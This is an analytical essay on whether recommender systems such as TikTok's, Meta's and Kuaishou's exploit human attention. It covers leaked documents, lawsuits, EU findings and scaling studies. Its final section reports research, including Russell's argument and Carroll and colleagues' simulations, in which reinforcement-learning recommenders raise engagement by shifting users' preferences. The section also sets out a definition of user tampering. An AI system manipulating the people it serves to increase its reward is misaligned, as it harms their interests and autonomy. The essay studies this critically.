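People who describe recommenders as powerful optimizers of human attention usually cite TikTok. The app, developed by the Chinese company ByteDance, opens on "For You", an endless feed of short videos that fill the screen and play automatically. In one of the company's own tests, teenagers spent an average of 108.5 minutes a day on the app, as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr reported in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). It is much less clear how much of that time is due to the recommender.

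### Who watches what

TikTok relies mainly on an interest graph, a record of who watches what, whereas Facebook built its original feed on a social graph, a record of who knows whom. If two strangers watch the same dozen beekeeping videos to the end and one then finishes a thirteenth, TikTok's software can recommend it to the other. A new user can therefore get an entertaining feed without friends on the app, and a video maker with no followers can still find an audience. Dittmer (2026) says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok led social media's move away from people's real-world connections.

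An interest graph needs a lot of evidence about what people like, and short videos provide it quickly. An hour of 20-second videos yields 180 judgments, each with a watch time, compared with six from an hour of ten-minute videos.

Viewers' judgments are also easier to interpret on TikTok. When several posts share a screen, the software can't reliably detect which one a person is looking at, and people may not click a thumbnail because they didn't notice it. TikTok shows one video at a time, so a swipe after two seconds is a fairly clear rejection. The technology writer Eugene Wei, in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, describes this as a design that helps the algorithm "see".

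Suppose someone watches most videos for about 10 seconds but cooking videos for about 18, and individual watch times have a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The average over ten cooking videos will usually be within 2.5 seconds of 18, so ten are enough to distinguish a real interest from chance. In an hour, the feed could test 18 topics with ten videos each. With ten-minute videos, the same test would take 30 hours.

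### The formula in "TikTok Algo 101"

In December 2021, *The New York Times* reported on an internal TikTok document that explained the recommender to employees. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists the algorithm's four main goals as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* reports that the document was titled "TikTok Algo 101" and that the company aimed to increase its daily users by improving retention and time spent.

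The document included a scoring formula, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted:

score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play).

The *Times* did not define the terms, but *What makes TikTok tick* interprets *P* and *E* as a model's predictions for one user and one video, and *V* as the value the company places on each action. The document called the equation "highly simplified".

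The formula is a weighted sum like X's. The invented example below shows how much the playtime term can matter. Its weights are 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 0.2 for each second of viewing and 1 for a play. The example assumes that a play is certain because videos start automatically.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected viewing | Score | Score without playtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
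| Video A | 8% | 1% | 8 seconds | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Video B | 2% | 1% | 25 seconds | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Viewers are four times as likely to like Video A, but Video B ranks first because they will keep watching it.

The computer scientist Julian McAuley reviewed the document for the *Times* and found the method reasonable but traditional. As quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), he attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data, highly engaged users and a setting where people readily accept recommendations, rather than to "some algorithmic magic."

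### Training by the minute

ByteDance engineers described one of the company's recommendation systems in more detail the following year, in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). They note that a person's interests can change from one minute to the next. A model retrained only occasionally will miss such changes, so Monolith keeps learning while it is in use.

The system records what each user does and matches each action with information about the item and the user. A training copy of the model learns from these examples as they arrive. About once a minute, it sends its changes to the copy that makes recommendations.

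The full model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. But most of it consists of rows of numbers that describe particular users and items, and only a small fraction of these rows change in any minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed rows would come to about 400 megabytes. Monolith can therefore update its description of a person or a video within minutes. The shared parts of the model, which hold its general rules for matching people with videos, change more slowly, so the system updates them once a day.

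Liu and colleagues tested the value of fresh data on a public dataset of advertising clicks. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than an unclicked one.

| Time between updates | With continuous training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Continuous training helped, but updating ten times as often added only 0.14 percentage points. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure much more, by 14% to 18% on each day. Neither test measured whether people stayed longer. *Monolith* mentions short videos as a use for such systems, but the product it names is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. The paper is therefore good evidence of what ByteDance could build in 2022, but weaker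 evidence of how the For You feed worked.

### How quickly the feed narrows

Outsiders can study TikTok's feed with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that follow a script. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* ran dozens of them, each with assigned interests. According to *How TikTok’s Algorithm Figures You Out*, the accounts revealed these interests only by how long they watched each video and whether they rewatched it. The feed matched the interests within an hour or two, which is roughly 180 to 360 videos at 20 seconds each.

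*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that automated accounts lack the diversity of real ones. A script that always lingers on one subject is easier for the recommender to learn than a person who likes several things and gets distracted. The study instead used data donation, in which people request their own viewing records from TikTok and share them.

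*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used real users' records to estimate how many recommendations reflected interests the users had already shown. The researchers compared each video with a window of earlier ones and labeled it as either exploiting a known interest or exploring. They labeled slightly more than half of the videos as exploiting an interest, but their method also gave that label to around 20% of videos in a randomized comparison. They concluded that the true share was between 30% and 50% of a user's first thousand videos, which take about five and a half hours to watch at 20 seconds each.

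Past behavior therefore left at least half of the videos unexplained. Some were probably popular with everyone, and others may have been tests of new interests. The method could also have missed similarities that TikTok's model detects. For real users, the unexplained share stayed fairly constant over time, which does not fit the idea that feeds keep narrowing toward a single subject. This is an average, though, so a few people's feeds could still have narrowed severely.

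Donated records have gaps too. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) collected histories covering 170 to 450 days and found that TikTok's lists of liked and shared videos were incomplete. The study also had to leave out videos that had since disappeared. If TikTok removes harmful videos more often than others, studies like this will underestimate how many harmful videos people saw.

TikTok's employees ran their own tests. One employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain and reported that it took 20 minutes, or about 60 videos, to "drop into 'negative' filter bubble", according to Allyn and colleagues. Because the employee chose to follow those accounts, the test shows how strongly the feed responds to such a choice, not how often it leads other people to sad videos. The employee also said the videos had lowered their mood, though they were otherwise in high spirits at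 the time.

Viewing time can also grow quickly. Shellen (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* finding that, among people who typically used TikTok for roughly 30 minutes a day, more than three-quarters were averaging nearly twice that after a month. However, people selected for low use at one time will often use an app more later, whatever its recommender does.

### What 260 videos can show

The employee tests became public by mistake. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and blacked out confidential passages in the complaint, but reporters could read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the whole document. A TikTok spokesperson said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

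The best-known figure concerns what TikTok called the "habit moment", when a new user has watched 260 videos within a week of opening an account. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, it came from internal presentations about keeping users. Kentucky's lawyers went further, claiming that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. They assumed that every video lasts only 8 seconds and that the person watches all 260 in a row:

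260 × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds, or about 35 minutes.

At 20 seconds each, 260 videos take 87 minutes. Spread over the week, that is about 12 minutes a day.

A company can find such a threshold by comparing new users who stay with those who leave, but the comparison doesn't show whether watching more videos made anyone stay. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and half of them enjoy short videos. Of that half, 80% watch at least 260 videos in the first week, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that 90% of those who enjoy short videos become regular users, compared with 10% of the others, however many videos they watch that week.

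| | People | Become regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Watched 260 videos or more | 450 | 365 (81%) |
| Watched fewer | 550 | 135 (25%) |

The threshold predicts very well who will stay, even though in this example the number of videos has no effect on anyone. To find out whether it affects real users, TikTok would have to limit some randomly chosen newcomers to fewer than 260 videos and see whether they left at a higher rate than other newcomers.

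The figure is good evidence that TikTok looked for early signs of lasting use and wanted more people to show them. Kentucky called what followed "addiction," but the threshold alone is not evidence that users lost self-control.

Other documents deal more directly with self-control. One internal report called compulsive use of the app "rampant", and another document said that minors lack the executive function to control their screen time. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes, and their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Kentucky alleges, according to ABC News, that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if it cut use by more than 10%. In the 2020 experiment, adults cut their use by 16% when they set their own limits and mostly couldn't override them immediately. The two groups were different, but the contrast suggests that TikTok's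 prompt had so little effect more because users could easily dismiss it than because they wanted to keep watching.

The documents also describe an investigation TikTok carried out after *Forbes* reported in 2022 on the sexual exploitation of minors in its live broadcasts. An official concluded that the content with the highest engagement "may not be the content we want on our platform", according to Allyn and colleagues.

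### The model, the format, the videos or the missing menu

Several features of TikTok could explain its hold on people, and only one of them is a better model.

In *TikTok and the Sorting Hat*, Wei attributes TikTok's success mainly to its algorithm. Two designers in Shanghai made an app that succeeded in countries whose cultures they barely knew, because a responsive and accurate algorithm could learn local tastes from users' behavior. An unnamed TikTok executive likewise said that children watch because the algorithm is "really good", though executives have an incentive to praise their own product.

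TikTok's format could matter as much as its model. Full-screen videos produce the feedback that makes the model accurate, so an ordinary model might do well with TikTok's data, as McAuley suggested.

The supply of videos matters too. As with headlines, the best of a larger set is usually better, and a feed that can draw on everything people upload has far more candidates than one limited to friends' posts. A larger supply helps most when the model predicts well enough to find the best videos.

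TikTok also starts a video without first showing a menu, and moving to the next one takes only a swipe. On Netflix or YouTube's homepage, people look over several options and can decide that none is worth their time. In the Netflix experiment, turning off autoplay shortened sessions even though the recommendations stayed the same, so removing a decision can keep people watching longer without a better recommendation model.

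Rivals' adoption of the short-video format is a partial test of the format's effect on viewing. Instagram introduced Reels in 2020, and YouTube followed with Shorts. Both already had strong recommenders and enormous audiences, so their decision to copy the format suggests they thought it added something their models lacked. But the format also gave their models denser feedback and brought in a new supply of videos, so even a large rise in viewing would not have shown whether the format itself, the feedback or the new videos caused it.

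Friends also help keep people on TikTok, despite its interest graph. In the study of American college students, the average payment students wanted for quitting TikTok fell by 29% when they assumed that researchers had asked other students to quit too. For Instagram, it fell by 21%.

TikTok's American business could provide another test of whether the recommender affects viewing. In 2025, US officials described a plan for American investors to oversee the app in the United States and license a copy of its algorithm from China. If the new operators changed only the model, a fall in viewing would be evidence that the old model had mattered. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because some people might leave over the new owners' politics, and the operators might change which videos they allow. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would avoid both problems.

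### The European Commission's case

The European Commission has been investigating TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act since February 2024. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 of the act requires large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks.

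On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke these rules. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says the time-management tools are easy to dismiss, which is consistent with TikTok's own test of the 60-minute prompt. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

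Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, as Isola notes, and a further set on November 6 concerned the recommender itself. The Commission objected that watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads the For You feed to recommend more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission also thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. If so, a person can tell TikTok that they don't want videos about weight loss and still get more of them because they keep watching. This would be a clear exploit of attention, since the videos hold the person's attention even after the person has rejected them.

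TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct control over what they see, in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The law requires TikTok to offer a feed without personalization, but only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to an unnamed Commission official cited in Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). The rest may prefer the personalized feed or not know that there is another one.

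In November the Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. In the invented example above, this would put Video A ahead of Video B. It would also leave the model with much less to learn from, since someone who likes one video in 20 gives nine likes an hour, compared with 180 watch times. If TikTok made this change and left the format alone, the effect on viewing would be some of the best evidence yet of how much its ability to keep people watching depends on what the model learns from watch time.

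None of these findings is final. As of November 24, the Commission had not fined TikTok, which can still respond to the November findings and offer changes to avoid a penalty. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ByteDance hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook in July, and a spokesperson said in September that both Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments, according to Eunews (2026).

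## Whether more capable recommenders have extracted more engagement

The fourth premise is that stronger search found more potent exploits. If so, recommenders should hold people for longer as their models, data and computing power grow. Removing the ranking from a feed sharply reduces the time people spend on it. But once a feed has good ranking, a better model typically adds only a fraction of a percent to that time, and it is hard to tell how much of the yearly growth in time spent comes from many such gains.

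### Accuracy, lift and total time

Reports of progress in recommenders use three measures that are easy to confuse. The first, offline accuracy, is how well a model predicts behavior the company has already recorded. Engineers hold back the end of each person's history, have the model rank the items the person could have chosen next, and check where it ranked the one they chose. A common score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a model 1 if that item came first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, then averages over many cases.

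Lift in an A/B test measures what people do differently because of the new model. Total time spent is the time all users combined spend on the app in a quarter or a year, for any reason.

Suppose a new model moves a cooking video from fifth place to first for someone who would have scrolled down and watched it anyway. The reciprocal rank rises from 0.2 to 1, but the person's viewing time stays the same. If the model also finds a few more videos they like, an A/B test may show a rise in viewing time, yet total time on the app can still fall that year because a rival has launched something better. Of the three measures, only the A/B test isolates the model's effect on engagement, so it is the most direct evidence on the premise.

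### Feeds without ranking or personal data

The largest contrast researchers have tested is between a ranked feed and an unranked one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested it with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The more than 20,000 participants on each platform were heavier users than most, so the study compares their time on the platform with that of the average American user.

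| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 73% above average | 37% above average | −21% |
| Time on Instagram | 107% above average | 84% above average | −11% |

The last column is one level divided by the other (1.37/1.73 for Facebook). Dividing the other way shows that ranking added about 26% to the time these people spent on Facebook and 12.5% to their time on Instagram. But their political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party and their views on issues, did not change detectably.

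The experiment may overstate what ranking adds. People had chosen whom to follow while software was hiding most of those accounts' posts, and they would probably have followed fewer accounts if they had always used a chronological feed. Some of the lost time also appears to have gone to other apps. But these feeds consisted mostly of posts from friends and followed accounts, and ranking may add more to a feed like TikTok's, which draws on videos from strangers. Without ranking, that feed would show the latest uploads from anyone, which few people would watch for long.

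In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report an experiment covering about 556,000 customers of the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. They stopped the homepage recommender from using personal data for a randomly chosen group. The recommender then concentrated on fewer products. Clicks on its recommendations fell by about three-quarters and purchases through them by about four-fifths. Browsing fell by only about a third, perhaps because people will look through a mediocre list for a while before giving up.

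Both experiments removed something basic from a recommender. They show that a ranker with useful data keeps people more engaged than one without it, but not what happens when a company makes an already good ranker ten times larger.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers first used such formulas for language models, and *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, applied them to recommenders. Their design, HSTU, treats a person's history as a sequence and predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its accuracy improved predictably as they increased training computing power about a thousandfold. They also reported a 12.4% improvement in one kind of engagement in an A/B test, but this was not a measure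 of total time.

HSTU's accuracy fitted a simple formula in which every tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount. This cannot continue forever, because no model can be right more than 100% of the time. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, compared that formula with one that has a ceiling, using models at Netflix with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters in their main network. They fitted

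*P*(*N*) = *P*₀ − (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*a*),

where *P* is the MRR of a model with *N* parameters, *P*₀ is the ceiling, and *N*₀ and *a* determine how quickly the model approaches it. Each tenfold increase in size then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. The two formulas can look alike at first and then separate, as in this invented example, where the ceiling is 0.60 and each tenfold increase closes half of the gap:

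| Parameters | MRR without a ceiling | MRR with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| 10 billion | 0.80 | 0.59 |

At Netflix, the formula with a ceiling fitted better on all three tasks Xu and colleagues studied. It reduced the typical error by 48% for long-term taste, 62% for short-term engagement, and 15% for behavior that depends mostly on timing or on which titles are available. The fitted ceiling for short-term engagement was 0.604, close to what the largest models had already achieved, so making them larger would add little. The ceiling for long-term taste was 0.311, and the models were still some way below it.

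These ceilings are rough. Including a ceiling gives the formula a third adjustable number, which will usually improve the fit even if the ceiling isn't real. For the third task the fitted ceiling was 1.075, although an MRR can't exceed 1, which Xu and colleagues attribute to estimation error. A ceiling also depends on the data and on what engineers train the model to predict. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on the next five titles instead of only the next one, its accuracy on long-term taste rose by 19.6% in a setting where recommendations were computed immediately, but it became less accurate on the other two tasks.

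Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, found that a formula without a ceiling also fitted very well. They made more than 40 changes to the designs, training methods and data of several recommenders, and error almost always fell along a smooth curve as the models and datasets grew. One exception was a small language model that got much worse when its prompts included film genres. The results from Netflix and Meta don't necessarily conflict, since a curve that eventually flattens can look like one that never does if the models are too small.

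The practical use of these curves is to make the search for better models cheaper. In one case, adding film genres made a larger model worse when it had little training data and better when it had more, so a single small test would have led engineers to reject a useful change. Chen, Su and colleagues instead train at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale and extend the curve. If they shrink the model and the data together, the cost of each run falls with the square of the scale, and the five runs together cost 55% as much as one full run:

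0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55.

None of these curves plots time spent. Chen, Su and colleagues cite the HSTU paper for the claim that a 0.1% reduction in a model's error typically raises "topline metrics" by more than 0.5%, but they don't say which metrics. Xu and colleagues compared Netflix's 1-billion-parameter model with the 2-million-parameter one for a week on requests from a million users, and found that the larger model was 7.4% to 22.5% more accurate on the three tasks. The larger model also had other improvements, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Viewers never saw its recommendations, so the test could not affect how much they watched. Xu and colleagues mention positive results from later A/B tests but give no figures.

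### What better models add in live tests

Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video platforms, has published both offline and online results for new models. *GEMs* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that can use up to 100,000 of a person's past actions, and reports a seven-day A/B test against a model that used only the latest 256. *UniFormer* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model whose main parts were all enlarged together, and reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou's largest short-video channel.

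| | GEMs | UniFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.13% | +0.10% |
| Total time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.17% | +0.26% |
| Time watching videos, Kuaishou | +0.20% | +0.73% |
| Time watching videos, Kuaishou Lite | +0.35% | +1.11% |

The gains in accuracy were far larger for GEMs. It included the right video among its top 100 about 21% more often than the best earlier method. An offline comparison between the full model and a version limited to the latest 256 actions matches the live test even more closely. The model finds a video in three steps, narrowing the choice each time, and after the last step the full version still had the right video 43% more often than the limited one. In the live test, an improvement of roughly that kind raised total time in the app by 0.13% to 0.17%. Zhou and colleagues caution that offline gains do not necessarily carry over to real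 products.

For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on the app, 0.17% is about 10 seconds. That person would not notice, but if each of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users stayed 10 seconds longer, total time on the app would rise by over a million hours a day.

The lifts may be small partly because many videos would please a viewer about equally. A model loses accuracy when it misses the exact video someone would have watched next, but the viewer may be just as happy with another. Some of the extra viewing also replaces other activity in the app. UniFormer raised watch time by several times as much as total app time, so people must have spent a smaller share of each visit on other things, such as browsing or reading comments. Predicting the next action also differs from choosing a sequence of videos that keeps someone watching, which is one reason companies have tried reinforcement learning.

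Meta reported a comparable figure in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Chief financial officer Susan Li said the company's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The improvement combined a new model design, faster computation and longer user histories. Li said that time spent and reshares showed "particular strength" but gave no figures for them, so the effect on time may have been larger.

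EA's system for adjusting game difficulty produced larger lifts, but EA compared it with random boards, while Kuaishou and Meta compared new models with rankings their engineers had been improving for years. A recommender can be very effective overall at keeping people engaged even if a new model adds only a small lift over an already strong ranking.

### Meta's figures for time spent

On the same call in July 2026, Meta reported much larger growth in total time. Time on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, which Li said was "largely driven" by better recommendations. Time spent watching video on Facebook had risen by 9% worldwide and by more than 10% in the United States and Canada, where she credited improvements in ranking.

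Meta had made similar claims about the third quarter of 2025. Better recommendations increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10%, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* adds that people were spending over 30% more time on Instagram videos than a year earlier.

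These percentages measure different things. The 10% rise on Threads is a lift if ranking changes caused it. Instagram's 30% is growth in one kind of content, and it could include time people previously spent on photos there. Figures for a whole app also depend on how many people use it. Meta (2026) reported that 3% more people used at least one of its apps each day in the third quarter of that year than a year before. If the number of people watching Facebook videos had also grown by 3%, a 9% rise in total viewing would be a rise of about 5.8% per person (1.09/1.03).

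A change in the mix of users can also raise average viewing. If an app gains a million users in a country where people watch a lot of video, the average rises even if nobody changes their habits. The supply of videos matters too. By July 2026, over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Meta credits systems that find new posts faster, but those systems would be of little use without enough new posts worth recommending. AI-generated videos could increase the supply further.

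The highlights of Meta's third-quarter results include the number of people using its apps and a 10% rise in ads shown, but not time spent. Ads shown are a poor measure of time spent, because Meta can show more of them in the same time. Future usage totals will also reflect Meta's settlement with US states, in which it agreed to limit how much children and teenagers use its apps, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. If those limits work, time on Instagram could fall while its recommender keeps improving.

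### Whether small lifts add up to yearly growth

A company that launches many small improvements could in principle produce growth like Meta's. If 50 launches in a year each add 0.2% to time spent, the total increase is

1.002⁵⁰ − 1 = 10.5%.

Meta's largest Reels ranking release raised sessions by 0.15%. If time spent rose by the same percentage, it would take 64 such gains to reach 10%, or more than one a week. If time rose three times as much as sessions, about 21 would be enough. Meta can also improve other parts of Instagram, including the main feed, where early results from the new Reels model looked comparable. Ranking changes could therefore explain a large share of Instagram's growth, but only if there were many of them and their effects accumulated.

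Lifts often don't add up that neatly. Two new models may recommend the same overlooked videos, so launching both gains little more than launching one. Some effects fade as the novelty wears off, after a week-long test has ended. The winner's curse also inflates the lifts measured for launches, as it does for headline tests. If only 60% of each measured 0.2% lift were real and lasting, 50 launches would add 6.2% instead of 10.5%. Models also go out of date as people and videos change, so some launches may only restore what the previous model has lost.

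A long-term comparison group would avoid most of these problems. Meta could keep a random 1% of users on last year's ranking and, after twelve months, compare how much time they spend with how much everyone else does. The difference would be the combined effect of all the launches, including any overlap or fading. Companies keep such groups for some purposes, but when Li attributed Instagram's growth to recommendations, she did not explain how Meta had separated the effect of recommendations from other causes.

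Meta is also increasing the number of changes it can try. It uses agents based on large language models to evaluate content and test changes to the ranking, and Li said the number of launches from these agents grew in the first half of 2026. She saw "further headroom" for better recommendations into 2027. Testing more changes usually turns up a better one, as with headlines, but how much better depends on whether exceptional improvements remain.

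### Waking hours and rival apps

No recommender can take more time than people have. If someone's daily use of an app started at 100 minutes and grew by 10% every year, it would reach 985 minutes after 24 years, more than the 960 minutes in a 16-hour waking day. Growth would have to slow long before then, since people also work, eat and look after their children. A recommender could therefore keep getting better at holding attention while each improvement added less time than the last.

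This limit makes time spent a poor measure of a recommender's influence on heavy users. Ad clicks and purchases have more room to grow, since someone can click twice as many ads without spending an extra minute on the app. Meta says newer models that analyze users and ads raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. In the Alibaba experiment, clicks and purchases changed much more than browsing. If stronger models are finding better ways to influence people, the effect may appear in purchases sooner than in time spent, although a more relevant ad can also be more useful to the person who clicks it.

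Competition between apps makes the totals harder to interpret. Suppose people spend an hour a day on each of two apps. Each company tests a new ranking on a small group and finds a 1% increase in time spent, all of it taken from the other app. When both companies launch, the gains cancel and total screen time stays the same, even though both tests were accurate. But flat totals do not prove that better ranking has no effect. If only one company had improved its ranking, the other would have lost 1% of its users' time.

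### Who publishes the numbers

Published lifts probably overstate what a typical new model achieves. Almost all of the evidence about recent models comes from the companies that built them, and a team is more likely to publish if its model works. A model with a small effect will look successful only if chance inflates its measured gain. In the Kuaishou test of GEMs, the 95% confidence interval for total app time ran from 0.07% to 0.19%, so a lift below about 0.06% would not have been statistically significant. If a similar model had a true effect of 0.03%, a test of that size would find a significant gain only about one time in six, and the measured gain would then be at least twice the true one.

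Meta has a further reason to credit its models for rising time spent. It expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI, and investors want to know what they are getting for the money. On earnings calls, rising time spent is evidence that the investment is paying off. The same growth can be evidence against Meta in court, which gives it a reason to downplay the increase, but on earnings calls the company chooses which growth figures to present and how to explain them.

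### More engagement or more potent exploits

Even a precise measurement of extra time would not show whether it came from exploits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session lengths can't distinguish content that is more valuable from content that is more moreish. Li called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", and Zhou and colleagues wrote that longer watching time improves the user's experience. Either claim may still be true of a particular release.

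A stronger model could even reduce exploitation. Meta says it is giving its models more detail about past behavior so they can learn which kinds of engagement people value, and that it uses AI to reduce the share of low-quality content. If that works, people may stay longer because the feed wastes less of their time. On Twitter, however, ranking increased time spent but barely changed how much people wanted to see the tweets.

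To test the premise directly, a company could randomly assign people to recommenders of different sizes for several months, keeping the videos and app the same. It would record how long they stayed and offer them time limits like those in the 2020 screen-time experiment. If people with the largest model spent more time on the app and also set stricter limits than people with smaller ones, that would be good evidence that stronger search produces more potent exploits. If they stayed longer but didn't set stricter limits, better recommendations would be the more likely explanation. The published results from Kuaishou, Netflix and Meta include accuracy, viewing time and clicks, but no measure of whether people wanted to limit their own use.

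## Whether recommenders change the people they serve

A recommender that finds what already holds a person's attention is limited by that person's tastes and weaknesses. One that could change those tastes could also raise engagement by making the person's attention easier to hold. A test of a single post would miss this exploit, because the gain would come days or months later.

### Russell's argument

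In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can do better if it changes people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, instead of only showing them items they like to click on. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so he argues that the algorithm learns to make people more extreme, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results. In a later statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell said that recommenders gradually modify people's personalities as well as their preferences, making them "more predictable consumers of content".

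An algorithm can learn to change people to get more clicks only if three conditions hold. Its reward must add up over time, so that a possible click next month affects what it recommends today. Its recommendations must change people in ways that affect their later clicks. It must also be able to credit those later clicks to the recommendation that led to them.

### A dull video today

Suppose a recommender shows each user one video a day for two days. On the first day it can show a comedy clip or a rather dull introduction to chess. The chess video gives half its viewers a new interest, and they watch a 14-minute game the next day. Everyone else watches five minutes of comedy that day.

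| First video | Viewing on day 1 | Average viewing on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Introduction to chess | 2 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

A model that predicts how long people will watch the next video chooses the comedy clip, because 5 is more than 2. Reinforcement learning can find the better plan. In this method, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action and repeatedly adjusts it toward

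reward now + *γ* × value of the best action available next.

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The comedy clip is worth 5 + 5*γ* and the chess video 2 + 9.5*γ*, so the chess video is worth more if *γ* is above two-thirds.

Many people would be glad to discover chess. But the calculation would be the same if the first video made half of its viewers resent their neighbors and those viewers came back the next day for more. A model that predicts only the next response can also change people, but it will not accept less viewing today to get more tomorrow.

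### What the simulations built in

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change simulated users. Each user's tastes were a direction on a circle, and users preferred items that pointed the same way. Their tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the recommender to keep offering. The researchers made users whose tastes were near two points on the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there.

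The study compared three recommenders. One maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement. The third also used reinforcement learning but had a penalty for moving people's tastes too far.

| | Immediate engagement | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the chosen items by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
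| Value by the tastes users would have formed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by gathering users in one part of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The system that maximized immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The last row accounts for tastes changing anyway, using random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

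The penalty prevented most of the harm. It also reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the system with no planning, though Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight. A company that chose among the three systems by engagement would pick the one that changed people most.

The researchers acknowledge that they designed the setting so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their result is evidence that a planning system will find a way to increase its reward by changing people, if one exists. It does not show whether real people can be changed this way, and the researchers say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

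Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) name and define the problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's later preferences. This definition excludes a system that changes people only as a side effect of showing them what they already like.

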